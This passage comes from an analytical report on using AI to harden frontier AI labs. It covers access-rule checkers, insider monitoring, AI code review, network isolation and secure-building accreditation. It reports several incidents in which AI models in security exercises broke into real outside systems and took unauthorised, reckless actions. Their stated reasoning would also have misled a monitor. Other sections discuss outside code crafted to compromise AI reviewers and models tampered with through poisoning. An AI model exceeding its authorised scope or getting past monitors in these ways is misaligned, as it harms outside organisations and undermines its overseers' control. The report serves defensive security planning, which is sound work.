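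A formal checker makes a model much better at writing access rules. Vatsa and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna on 200 requirements with known correct answers. Working directly from the text, the model wrote a rule that allowed exactly the right requests in 66% of cases. With their AutoCedar system, it did so in 89%. AutoCedar first splits the text into single conditions, which a person or another model approves, and calculates L and U from them. The model then writes a rule and revises it after each counterexample from the checker until the rule passes.

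Some of that gain may come from splitting up the text. Another experiment, on 100 tasks, measured the checker's contribution separately. GPT-5.5 solved 85 tasks in a single attempt, 94 when it could retry using the messages from Cedar's own tools, and all 100 when AutoCedar's feedback also indicated whether to tighten or loosen the rule. The full system cost about six cents per task.

Even so, AutoCedar got 22 of the 200 cases wrong, including three where it returned no rule. In the other 19, it returned a rule that had passed every check, so the limits must have been wrong or too loose. This is the same problem as proving a program correct against a bad specification.

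A lab can reduce these errors by training a model on its own systems. Zhou and colleagues found that after about a thousand examples from one invented organisation, a small model could handle nearly all new combinations of that organisation's requirements.

Many organisations have no complete written requirements to start from. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover them from the code, comments and documentation of 228 open-source projects. One set of models wrote the rules, and another wrote test requests with the expected decisions. Between 41% and 56% of the developers' policies, depending on the language, failed a basic validity check. At least 99% of the AI-written policies passed the same check after automatic repairs.

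The access rules' decisions matched the tests at least 98% of the time in one language, OpenFGA, but only 76% to 80% of the time in another, Rego. Some of the mismatches probably came from errors in the tests, because human reviewers found that 3% to 9% of the tests they sampled were wrong. Mostofa and colleagues warn that the rules and the tests may share mistakes, since both come from the same documents.

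Each project took about five minutes and cost $0.55 to $1.57, so AI is easily fast enough to satisfy premise 2 for access rules. Premise 3 also looks stronger for them than for most code, because people can review short limits and leave the rest to the checker.

### Watching what people and programs do

Access rules don't stop people from misusing access they need for their work. RAND's SL3 list therefore includes monitoring by people and by software that flags unusual behaviour. AI models might be able to review everything that happens inside a large lab, which no security team could do.

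By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". In its October roadmap updates, the company reported progress on several other goals but didn't mention this one.

Much of the work is collecting logs, which a lab's code store, training machines and cloud accounts may all keep in different formats. AI can write most of the software that combines them. But the combined logs would be valuable to a spy, and RAND calls for hardware to protect the monitoring logs at SL4.

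False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a lab logs a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. If each of those 100 daily false alarms takes half an hour to investigate, the lab needs six or seven people to do this full-time. If a real theft attempt happens once a year, they will investigate about 36,500 false alarms in that time, and will probably stop looking closely long before the real one comes. A second model could dismiss most of the false alarms, but it might also dismiss the real one.

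*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) presents a scoring system that raised false alarms when administrators did ordinary maintenance with unfamiliar tools. It also gave scores that were too low when an attacker spaced out requests to look normal. The data came from a single test account, but both errors would probably be worse at a frontier lab, because researchers there try new tools all the time and an OC5 attacker can work slowly for years.

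Exact checks avoid much of this trouble. Anthropic now digitally signs the text that passes between its models and its other internal systems, so that it can detect any alteration. This has already caught one very rare, harmless fault. A signature either matches or doesn't, so the lab doesn't have to guess what normal behaviour looks like. But a lab can't use signatures to judge whether a researcher with permission to open a file has a good reason to do so.

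### How many people need the weights

A model can list everyone with access who hasn't opened the weights in the last 90 days. Someone at the lab still has to decide who loses access, which is harder when it affects people who use the weights every week.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the lab drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. To ease this conflict, RAND suggests having people work through copy-resistant interfaces like those on its SL3 list. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues keep work that needs the weights directly, such as training models and studying their inner workings, inside the enclaves, while other research happens elsewhere on the isolated network.

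Access logs can't settle the disagreement over how many people need direct access to the weights, because they record only who uses the weights with today's tools. If 300 people open the weights every month, perhaps 280 of them could work through a good interface instead. AI can help build that interface sooner, which makes it more practical to limit direct access to a small number of people. But the 280 still have to change how they work, and some experiments will become slower or impossible.

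Counting the people who have access to the weights also leaves out programs. A lab could limit access to 20 people and still have hundreds of programs and AI agents that can read the weights, as `eval-dashboard` could. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider threat, so a lab should count the agents that have access too.

Removing access can also break things. Suppose the dashboard reads `settings/` once a year to prepare a report. The 90-day log shows no reads, so the model removes that permission, and nobody notices until the report fails. A model can search the code for uses that the log missed, but it won't find a command that one employee types from memory every December. The lab therefore has to make the changes gradually and be ready to reverse them quickly.

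The time needed to collect logs and tighten access in stages limits how much time AI can save. If a lab collects logs for 90 days and then tightens access for one of its 12 teams each week, the review takes almost six months, even if AI writes all the new rules in an afternoon. That wouldn't delay a lab that is waiting years for a building, but for a lab that only wants to complete SL3, the review could take longer than the software work.

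## How far security work done by AI can be trusted

A lab that lets AI write its patches, translations and access rules still has to decide whether to use them near its weights. Premise 3 holds only if people and machines can check that work about as fast as the AI produces it. Machines can check some of it in minutes, but other work takes experts weeks to check, and for some claims no check is good enough.

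### What is cheap to check

Security work done by AI is easiest to check when a single example can show that a claim is true. If a model reports a flaw and supplies an input that crashes the program, an engineer can run the input to confirm the crash, without trusting the model or knowing how it found the flaw. A claim that a program has no flaws is harder to check, because no number of examples can establish it and a proof rules out only the flaws that its specification covers.

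Anthropic ran into this difference in 2026. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it reported three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Those reports were correct, but Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the many transcripts, and the agent missed some runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth case among the missed runs.

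Patches are harder to check than flaw reports. Rerunning the original attack shows whether the patch stops it, but a slightly different attack may still work. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) define a "fake fix" as a patch that passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw in place. They look for fake fixes using attacks hidden from the programmer. In their pilot with eight PhD students, two of the 16 patches written without AI were fake fixes, and none of the 16 written with AI help were. The pilot is far too small to show that AI does better, but it shows that people write fake fixes too.

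The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Security work | How to check it | Time to check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a flaw | Run an input that triggers it | Minutes | How serious it is |
| Access rule | Policy checker | Seconds | Whether the limits are right |
| Proof about a program | Proof checker | Minutes to hours | Whether the specification is right |
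| Configuration file | Scanner with the lab's own rules | Seconds | Risks that no rule covers |
| Translation into Rust | Compiler, and comparison with the old program | Hours to days | Behaviour the tests miss |
| Patch | Old attack, new attacks and regression tests | About a day | Whether the cause is gone |
| Network design or threat model | Expert argument, then red-teaming | Weeks to months | Almost everything |
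| Claim that an audit missed nothing | More audits, which can only disprove it | No limit | When to stop |

A threat model sets out who might attack and how, and most other security work depends on it. If the threat model leaves out contractors, for instance, every access rule could pass its checker even though a contractor could still read the weights.

### How often AI writes insecure code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what each program should do but never mentioned security. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of the tasks. Agents that took more steps did no better on security. The agents almost never wrote secure code when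 security depended on a policy nobody had told them about.

This doesn't mean three quarters of AI-written code is insecure. Every task came from a place in real software that had already had a security flaw, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. A lab would also ask for secure code.

Studies of more ordinary code disagree. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 public files credited to AI tools, though 39% of the files came from using AI to write documentation. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 samples and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI's code than in people's, but the models they tested are now old. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of weakness that was more common in changes written by five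 AI agents than in human ones. Passwords and keys were left in the code in 0.9% of the agents' changes, compared with 2.2% of the human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's did, and in many cases less often. It counted only changes that projects had accepted, so reviewers may already have removed the worst.

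The number of weaknesses found also depends on the tool used. *Broken by Default* (2026) used mathematical proofs to confirm flaws in 90 pieces of AI-written code. CodeQL, a widely used security scanner, found none of these flaws. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure.

AI may well write code about as secure as most people's, but that isn't good enough for a lab facing OC5 attackers, who may need only one flaw to get in. If AI also triples the amount of new code while the rate of flaws stays the same, the lab has three times as many new flaws to find.

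AI can add weaknesses while fixing others. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a few recurring weaknesses in security patches from AI agents, including injection flaws and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The paper didn't compare these patches with human ones. Cloudflare's faulty patches, by contrast, fixed the flaw but broke something else.

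### How much people can read

Human review is an imperfect safeguard, because professional developers often miss security problems even in their own work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, knowing that the researchers would assess security. None produced a fully secure program either way, and many didn't realise it.

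Engineers who know about a security danger may still not ask the AI to avoid it. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work with AI. None of the engineers put a security requirement in their first request, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, and that by then they are short of time.

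At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. In public projects, many changes get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes written by AI agents, of which about 39% had a recorded review. Of those reviewed changes, 59% were reviewed only by AI, so a person left a recorded review on about 16% of all the changes. Some maintainers may have read other changes without leaving a comment.

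An agent can also do damage that never appears in the code, for example by deleting data or reading a secret file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. A lab therefore can't rely on approval prompts alone to stop an agent from doing harm.

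In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes. He thinks people mostly rubber-stamp AI-written code, because it looks right and a real check takes too much effort. He proposes that other AI agents review it and call in people when they are unsure or the risk is high. The paper reports no new experiment, but the figures from He and colleagues support its point about rubber-stamping. Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes and security-critical paths in regulated systems. Code that touches model weights surely belongs in that category, so his argument applies mainly to the rest of a lab's software.

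By a rough calculation, human reviewers would fall far behind AI. According to figures Monperrus cites, developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review. If a lab has 200 engineers who each spend 15% of a 40-hour week on review, and a careful security review covers 100 lines an hour, they can review 120,000 lines a week. They would need about four and a half weeks to review a rewrite the size of Bun's, which AI finished in 11 days, and they could review nothing else in that time.

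### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

AI can review code as fast as AI writes it, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the writer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself. If the two models also come from the same family, they were trained on much the same material.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the flaws. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same flaws. The share that both miss is:

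q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Models can find many of their own errors when asked. In *Broken by Default*, they reviewed 89 pieces of their own flawed code and correctly called 70 of them vulnerable. This doesn't show how well the models can tell good code from bad, because every piece had a flaw and a model that called all code vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

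Using a different model for the second review probably helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different developer's model together found 56.7%, which still left more than two fifths undetected. But two reviews by the other developer's best model did about as well, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The study was small, and its sole author had to exclude some of the data.

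Song also cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which analysed more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models won't necessarily solve this problem.

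Adding a person to an AI reviewer seems to produce more varied criticism than adding a second AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which covers reviews of scientific papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. If security reviews are similar, a lab that already uses an AI reviewer gains more by adding a person than by adding another AI.

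A second reviewer can also make good code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that replaced correct logic with a version that failed hidden tests. It is safer to have the reviewer report problems and someone else test any change. People also need to screen the reports. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions.

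### Outside code that targets the reviewer

An attacker can also cause errors on purpose. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues warns that outside code may contain material designed to compromise AI tools that review or harden software. A successful attack could corrupt the lab's security work or help someone steal the weights.

This is a problem for a lab, because auditing its dependencies requires its models to read large amounts of code written by strangers. Monperrus, who favours AI review, agrees that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers don't face this danger.

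The draft requires a lab to receive all outside data in a staging area physically separated from its internal systems. Automated detectors screen the data there, and people examine what the detectors flag, or at least a sample of it. The lab also records which version of the detector screened each item, so it can rescan the data when detectors improve. But a well-disguised attack could pass without anyone reading it, because people mostly look at flagged items. According to the draft, the best available defences aren't good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

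The lab can limit the damage by giving the AI tools few powers. If a model can only report flaws, an attacker who misleads it can use it to hide a flaw but not to add one. A tool that rewrites code is more dangerous, because the attacker might get it to write the flaw. The lab should apply its strictest checks to tools that change code, and let neither kind of tool approve or sign anything.

### What Anthropic's models did during security tests

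A model might also do harm without an outside attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about the four cases in which its models entered real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice target. They were told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment connected them to it.

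In July the company said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had apparently believed everything was a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation after finding that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It also found that the models were reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions to complete the task, but it found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Its tests before release hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

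In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well this predicts their behaviour outside a simulation. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

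These tests differ from most hardening work because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. But a lab that uses AI for red-teaming also tells a model to attack, and the targets are the lab's own systems. The incidents suggest that such a model may go too far in pursuing its task, for example by damaging a system outside the exercise. They give much less reason to think it would secretly work for someone else, though four cases can't rule that out.

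One lesson from the incidents is that a lab should enforce limits at the network level rather than only write them in the instructions. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Another is that a lab should judge an AI's work by what the AI did, not by its explanation. Anthropic says it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and the model's reasoning in the most serious case would also have misled one of Anthropic's new AI monitors.

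### An insecure lab that secures itself

Using AI to harden a lab is also circular, because the lab's current security has to protect the model that is meant to improve it. The leading labs are at SL3 or slightly below, so a state may already have found a way in and could have tampered with that model. Nevo warns that before relying on a defensive AI system, people must be confident that nobody has compromised it, because a compromised one makes software less secure.

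Using a tampered model for security work mainly raises the risk of theft for future models. An attacker who can change a model's weights can probably copy them too, so the current model may already have been stolen. The lab would still want to protect its next model, but the tampered one may have left a weakness in the building intended for that model. An attacker might also influence a model without access to its weights, by poisoning its training data.

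Labs that use only human engineers have a similar problem, since a state may have recruited one of them. But that engineer would affect only some of the work, while thousands of copies of one tampered model could affect all of it at once.

Programmers have known about this kind of circularity since at least 1984, when Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out that a tampered compiler could put a hidden weakness into the programs it builds, including new compilers. One remedy is to repeat the build starting from an unrelated compiler and check that the results match exactly. A lab can't compare two AI models' work this way, because the models will write different programs even if neither has a problem.

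A lab can start with work that doesn't require trust in the model, such as proving that the enclave limits outgoing data. A small checker on a separate machine can verify the proof, though people have to make sure that it covers the program the lab actually runs. Once a few such barriers are in place, a flaw in other AI-written code does less damage. The checker, the machine and the people could also be compromised, but a lab can examine one small checker much more thoroughly than a frontier model.

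Having another company's model review the code would help too, since an attacker would have to tamper with both models. But sending code to a competitor's service reveals how the lab protects itself. The lab could instead run an openly available model on its own isolated machines, though in Song's study a weaker outside reviewer did not help.

### What the safeguards cost in time

The table gives rough estimates for software that runs near the weights. They assume the lab has assigned people to the work, so changes don't wait in a general queue. Monperrus says reviews routinely take more than a day to produce useful feedback.

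| Safeguard | What it helps against | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or policy checker | Errors and tampering, as far as the specification reaches | Minutes to hours per run, plus days to read each specification |
| Review by a different model | Some of the errors the first model missed | Hours per batch, plus days to sort out false alarms |
| Signed, repeatable builds | Someone swapping or altering an approved program | One to three months to set up, then minutes per release |
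| Staged release | Failures that the tests missed | Two to six weeks per batch |
| Human review of a small core | Bad designs, and errors that AI reviewers share | About five weeks for 50,000 lines |

In a repeatable build, two separate machines each build a program from the same source code, and the lab checks that the results are identical before signing. The signature shows that the program matches the code the reviewers approved, but not that they were right to approve it. In a staged release, the lab first installs the program on a few machines and then gradually on more. Sumner's Rust version of Bun took about five weeks to go from the main codebase to a released product.

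The estimate for human review assumes that two people read every line, each at 100 lines an hour for four hours a day. Reading 50,000 lines would then take 1,000 hours, or 25 working days for ten people. Cutting the core to 5,000 lines would reduce this to two or three days, which is another reason to shrink code before checking it.

If some of these steps overlap, the safeguards might add three or four months to work that AI could finish in weeks. Checking a small core may still not delay securing the lab's models. In the invented schedules, the software took 24 months without AI, and even a lab with no building or chips to wait for gained nothing from finishing it in less than 12. Software that takes six months, most of them for checking, would be ready well before the 12-month mark.

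Nobody can check all of a lab's code this way. At the same reading speed, 1,000 reviewers would need about ten years to read a billion lines once. A lab with that much code already runs a great deal that nobody has read closely, and AI will add more. The lab will have to let AI check most of this code and keep whatever only AI has checked away from the model weights.

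## Secure buildings and isolated networks

A lab that wants to keep unchecked code away from its model weights needs a secure place to store them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for storing them on a network with no outside connection, in a building that blocks stray radio signals and muffles conversations. AI can help plan such a building, but people have to build and test it.

### The building in the draft standard

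The draft takes most of its building rules from ICD 705, the directive that US intelligence agencies have followed since 2010 for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold their most sensitive material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the detailed rules in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

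Under the draft, any machine that can reach the protected material over a network must be in a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes, ducts or power lines. It must have motion detectors inside and no windows unless safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers when they leave, and within five minutes if they don't. Staff can't lock a hall of running servers in a container, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply and a lab would need guards on site.

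Red Zones also need protection against eavesdropping on stray signals, which the US government calls TEMPEST. Computers give off faint radio waves and cause small fluctuations in their power supply, and sensitive equipment can sometimes recover data from either. Shielding blocks the radio waves, and separate power equipment smooths out the fluctuations. Racks in the weight enclave have their own shielding, and nothing in the zone may be wireless. These leaks are probably too slow to carry a whole model, but they could carry a cryptographic key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key to decrypt them.

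People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Cables carrying the enclave's traffic out of the Red Zone run through hardened pipes with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for encrypted traffic too.

Each weight enclave has to fit in a single facility. The rest of the isolated network can extend to other places, including offices in cities, over encrypted links. This matters because frontier engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert, as Thiergart said in her 2025 talk. But each of those offices also has to be a Red Zone, so the lab has to build several secure sites instead of one.

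The building rules aren't finished. ICD 705 was written for rooms where people read documents and hold meetings, but an AI data centre needs huge amounts of power and cooling to pass through its walls. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres. A lab that starts building before those rules exist may have to redo some of the work.

### How long secure rooms take

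Most published timelines for building secure rooms are for government contractors' offices. Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs (secure rooms for classified work), says even the smallest project very rarely goes from bidding to move-in within six months. That process includes permits, construction and accreditation, the official approval a room needs before anyone can use it.

Accreditation alone can take longer than that. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the consultancy Plante Moran, gives six to 18 months for most SCIFs, not counting planning and construction, and says the whole process can take several years.

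Much of this time is spent waiting. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, collected data from 105 defence industry organisations for its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026). Contractors reported that accreditation took from several months to over a year. Times varied widely for similar rooms with similar paperwork, depending on which regional office reviewed them. One contractor submitted the same documents that another site had used, but its review took three times as long because its regional office asked for different evidence.

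AI data centres can be built quickly when they don't have to be SCIFs. xAI said it built the first stage of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024 by converting a disused factory. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first racks of chips about a year after construction began in June 2024. Neither site is known to follow ICD 705, and these figures probably exclude much of the time spent finding land and power.

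No frontier data centre has been built to SL5, so there is no measured time for building and accrediting one. According to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. A year of construction followed by six to 18 months of accreditation would take 18 to 30 months, plus planning. That is a guess based on two different kinds of building, and the real time could be longer, since larger and more complex rooms take longer to accredit.

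Money is less of a problem. Plante Moran estimates that larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot. At that rate, 100,000 square feet would cost about $50 million. A data hall would cost more than an office of that size because of its power and cooling, but Nevo already expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars.

### The paperwork and the waiting

Before the sponsor of a SCIF can get the concept approved, the project needs a risk assessment, a construction security plan and two checklists, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2026). AI could draft all of these and check that they agree with each other and with the drawings.

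One of the forms, ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, is 20 pages long. It asks which foreign nationalities will work in the building and whether any foreign national could touch the outside of the secure room's walls. A model could fill in the form in minutes, but it can't change who works near the room.

The times in this table are rough judgements, except for the document review and the accreditation range.

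| Step | Kind of work | Time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, security plan, checklists | Desk work | Weeks to months | Most of it |
| Drawings | Desk work | Months | Drafting and checking, but engineers have to approve them |
| Concept approval and building permits | Permission | Weeks to months | The applications |
| Shielding, doors and power equipment | Delivery | Months or longer | Very little, beyond getting orders in earlier |
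| Construction | Site work | Months for a room, about a year or more for a data centre | Some scheduling mistakes |
| Government review of the documents | Permission | Up to 90 days | Errors that would send the package back |
| Accreditation as a whole, including sound and TEMPEST tests | Inspection and permission | 6–18 months | The paperwork between visits |

Adamo Security's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project* gives the 90-day figure and recommends starting the checklists at the beginning, although they can't be finished until the room is built. Another set of drawings must show any differences between the plans and the finished building. AI could keep the checklists and drawings up to date during construction, so that the package is ready when the builders leave.

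Suppose a secure office takes 24 months: five for planning and drawings, eight for construction and 11 for accreditation. If AI cut planning and drawings to one month, the office would be ready in 20 months. If the lab instead got accreditation down to three months, the office would be ready in 16. With both changes, it would be ready in 12 months, and two-thirds of the saving would come from changing the approval process.

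The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would let the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, so the lab wouldn't have to join the government's queue. The lab's inspectors would still have to test the shielding and the doors, but they could test each part as soon as it was ready. The drawback is that the company that wants to open the building also decides whether it is secure enough. A lab that wants to handle classified information there, for example to get government help with vetting its staff, would probably need government accreditation anyway.

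Governments could also shorten the queue for accrediting secure buildings. MITRE's interviewees blamed delays on inconsistent reviews and a shortage of capacity rather than unclear standards, and MITRE recommends more accreditors and fixed deadlines. AI could help reviewers apply the same rules in every region. A president could probably help a lab more by treating its building as urgent and moving it to the front of the queue.

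### What isolation does to research

Researchers on an isolated network can't download a package, search the web or ask a supplier to log in and fix a machine. Everything from outside, including training data and software updates, has to pass through the screened staging area described earlier. In the weight enclave, where only tested and signed code may run, Thiergart and colleagues also forbid interactive coding, in which a programmer types a few lines, looks at the result and tries again. They allow quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

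Repairs take longer too. If a cooling controller fails, the supplier's engineer has to travel to the site and work under escort, and staff log everything the engineer does. The lab can reduce these delays by keeping spare parts and its own technicians on site, but it has to hire and vet those technicians first.

Training a model at several sites becomes especially awkward because the chips at different sites have to keep exchanging updates, often every few seconds. The draft forbids a direct network connection between weight enclaves, so any transfer that exceeds the limit on outgoing data has to be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day.

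A courier who carries five terabytes a day moves about 460 megabits per second on average, so delay is a bigger problem than capacity. Each site has to work for a day without the others' results. Unless researchers can find a training method that tolerates this, the lab has to fit each large training run into a single, larger building.

AI could make isolation easier. A lab can run its own models inside the network to answer many of the questions engineers would otherwise look up online, diagnose faults, and write small replacements for outside packages. Few organisations that have worked in SCIFs have had such tools, so their experience may overstate how much a lab would lose by isolating its network. But a model can't replace a failed power supply or speed up an experiment that is held up by data screening.

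### What two labs have tried

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a lab trying out isolation. One of the "moonshot" projects in its safety roadmap was to find out what its main work would look like under extreme security. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a long list of more ordinary security improvements. In the same update, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, based on its first discussions of the project.

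On 19 October the company reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices, and had studied the systems that would take longest to change before it could work without outside connections. Most of the effort went into prototype environments, where it ran workloads to test how much these practices would reduce productivity. It had not yet put the matching physical security in place. It had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems, and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

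The update gives no figure for the lost productivity, the number other labs would most like to know. It also doesn't withdraw the doubts from May. Anthropic could take only months to isolate a few systems that run finished models and still need more than two years to isolate its research.

The project had begun by early April, so it showed that a lab can build at least a prototype of the software side of isolation in well under a year. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work its own models did, so this is weak evidence that AI was the reason for the speed. Anthropic left the part that AI helps with least for later. In October, the company also added data centre physical security to its list of improvements, most of which it hopes to finish by July 2027.

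OpenAI had to isolate some of its research quickly after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many tasks involving its upcoming Astra model were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments.

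In October OpenAI went further and stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. This cuts off only the models and not the whole site, so it falls well short of the isolated network in the SL5 draft.

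OpenAI managed these changes in weeks or months because they didn't require a new building. Much of the delay came from checking and moving one research task after another. AI could speed up that kind of work, and OpenAI is already investing in using its models to test the new barriers continuously by attacking them. So AI might well shorten the move to an isolated network once the lab has a building for it.

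### Starting without the whole campus

A lab can start protecting its models before it has a complete SL5 data centre. Nevo proposes that the US government first fund small pilot sites that only run finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. Staff could learn their jobs there and solve design problems before anyone built at full scale. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if the model turned out after training to be dangerous or strategically important.

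A model moved into a pilot would already have spent months at a less secure site, where a spy might have copied it, and the lab would have to find and delete every copy left behind. A pilot that follows the draft also can't serve ordinary customers over the internet, because the draft forbids any outside connection. Thiergart has asked whether labs could keep running models for users at all at SL5. A pilot would therefore suit government work and the lab's own research better than a public chatbot.

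Using an existing secure building could save more time. According to Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited*, getting a former SCIF accredited again takes two months on average and sometimes only days, though a SCIF that has changed a lot must first meet current standards. Four companies told MITRE that approval to share a SCIF already in use took ten weeks on average, with the longest approvals taking a year.

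An agency can also refuse permission to share a secure room over a small detail. MITRE describes a company whose customer offered it space in a shielded, accredited room in the same building. The responsible agency refused to allow this, reportedly because of who controlled one door, and the company had to build another SCIF.

A lab could use existing SCIFs mostly as offices, because a rack of AI chips uses far more power than a meeting room and few SCIFs have the power supply or cooling for thousands of racks. The same is true of the prefabricated SCIFs described by Foerschler, an engineer, which arrive as trailers and need only a level pad and a power supply. Nevo wants the government to find out which government and commercial sites could be converted. Conversion will be hardest where the building lacks shielding, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend designing in TEMPEST protection from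 the start as far as possible.

Some isolated government systems already run AI. In June 2026, Palantir and NVIDIA began offering US agencies AI models that the agencies can run and train without a connection to outside networks (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). These are versions of NVIDIA's openly available models, so the offer shows that the software can work in isolation, but it provides little evidence about protecting a frontier model's weights or training one from scratch.

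The lab could also secure one hall of an existing data centre as a weight enclave and leave the rest of the campus as it is. This would protect the most valuable files first, and builders would have to seal and shield one hall instead of several buildings. It would not meet the draft's requirements, which put the whole isolated network in Red Zones. The hall would also still need chips with suitable security features, so finishing it early helps only if the chips arrive in time.

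### A limit on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data is probably the quickest of these physical measures, since a lab can install it at the edge of an enclave in a building it already has. A hardware device between the enclave and the rest of the network passes only so many bits per second, whatever the software on either side asks for. If S is the size of the weights in bytes and R is the limit in bits per second, copying the weights takes this many seconds:

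8 × S / R

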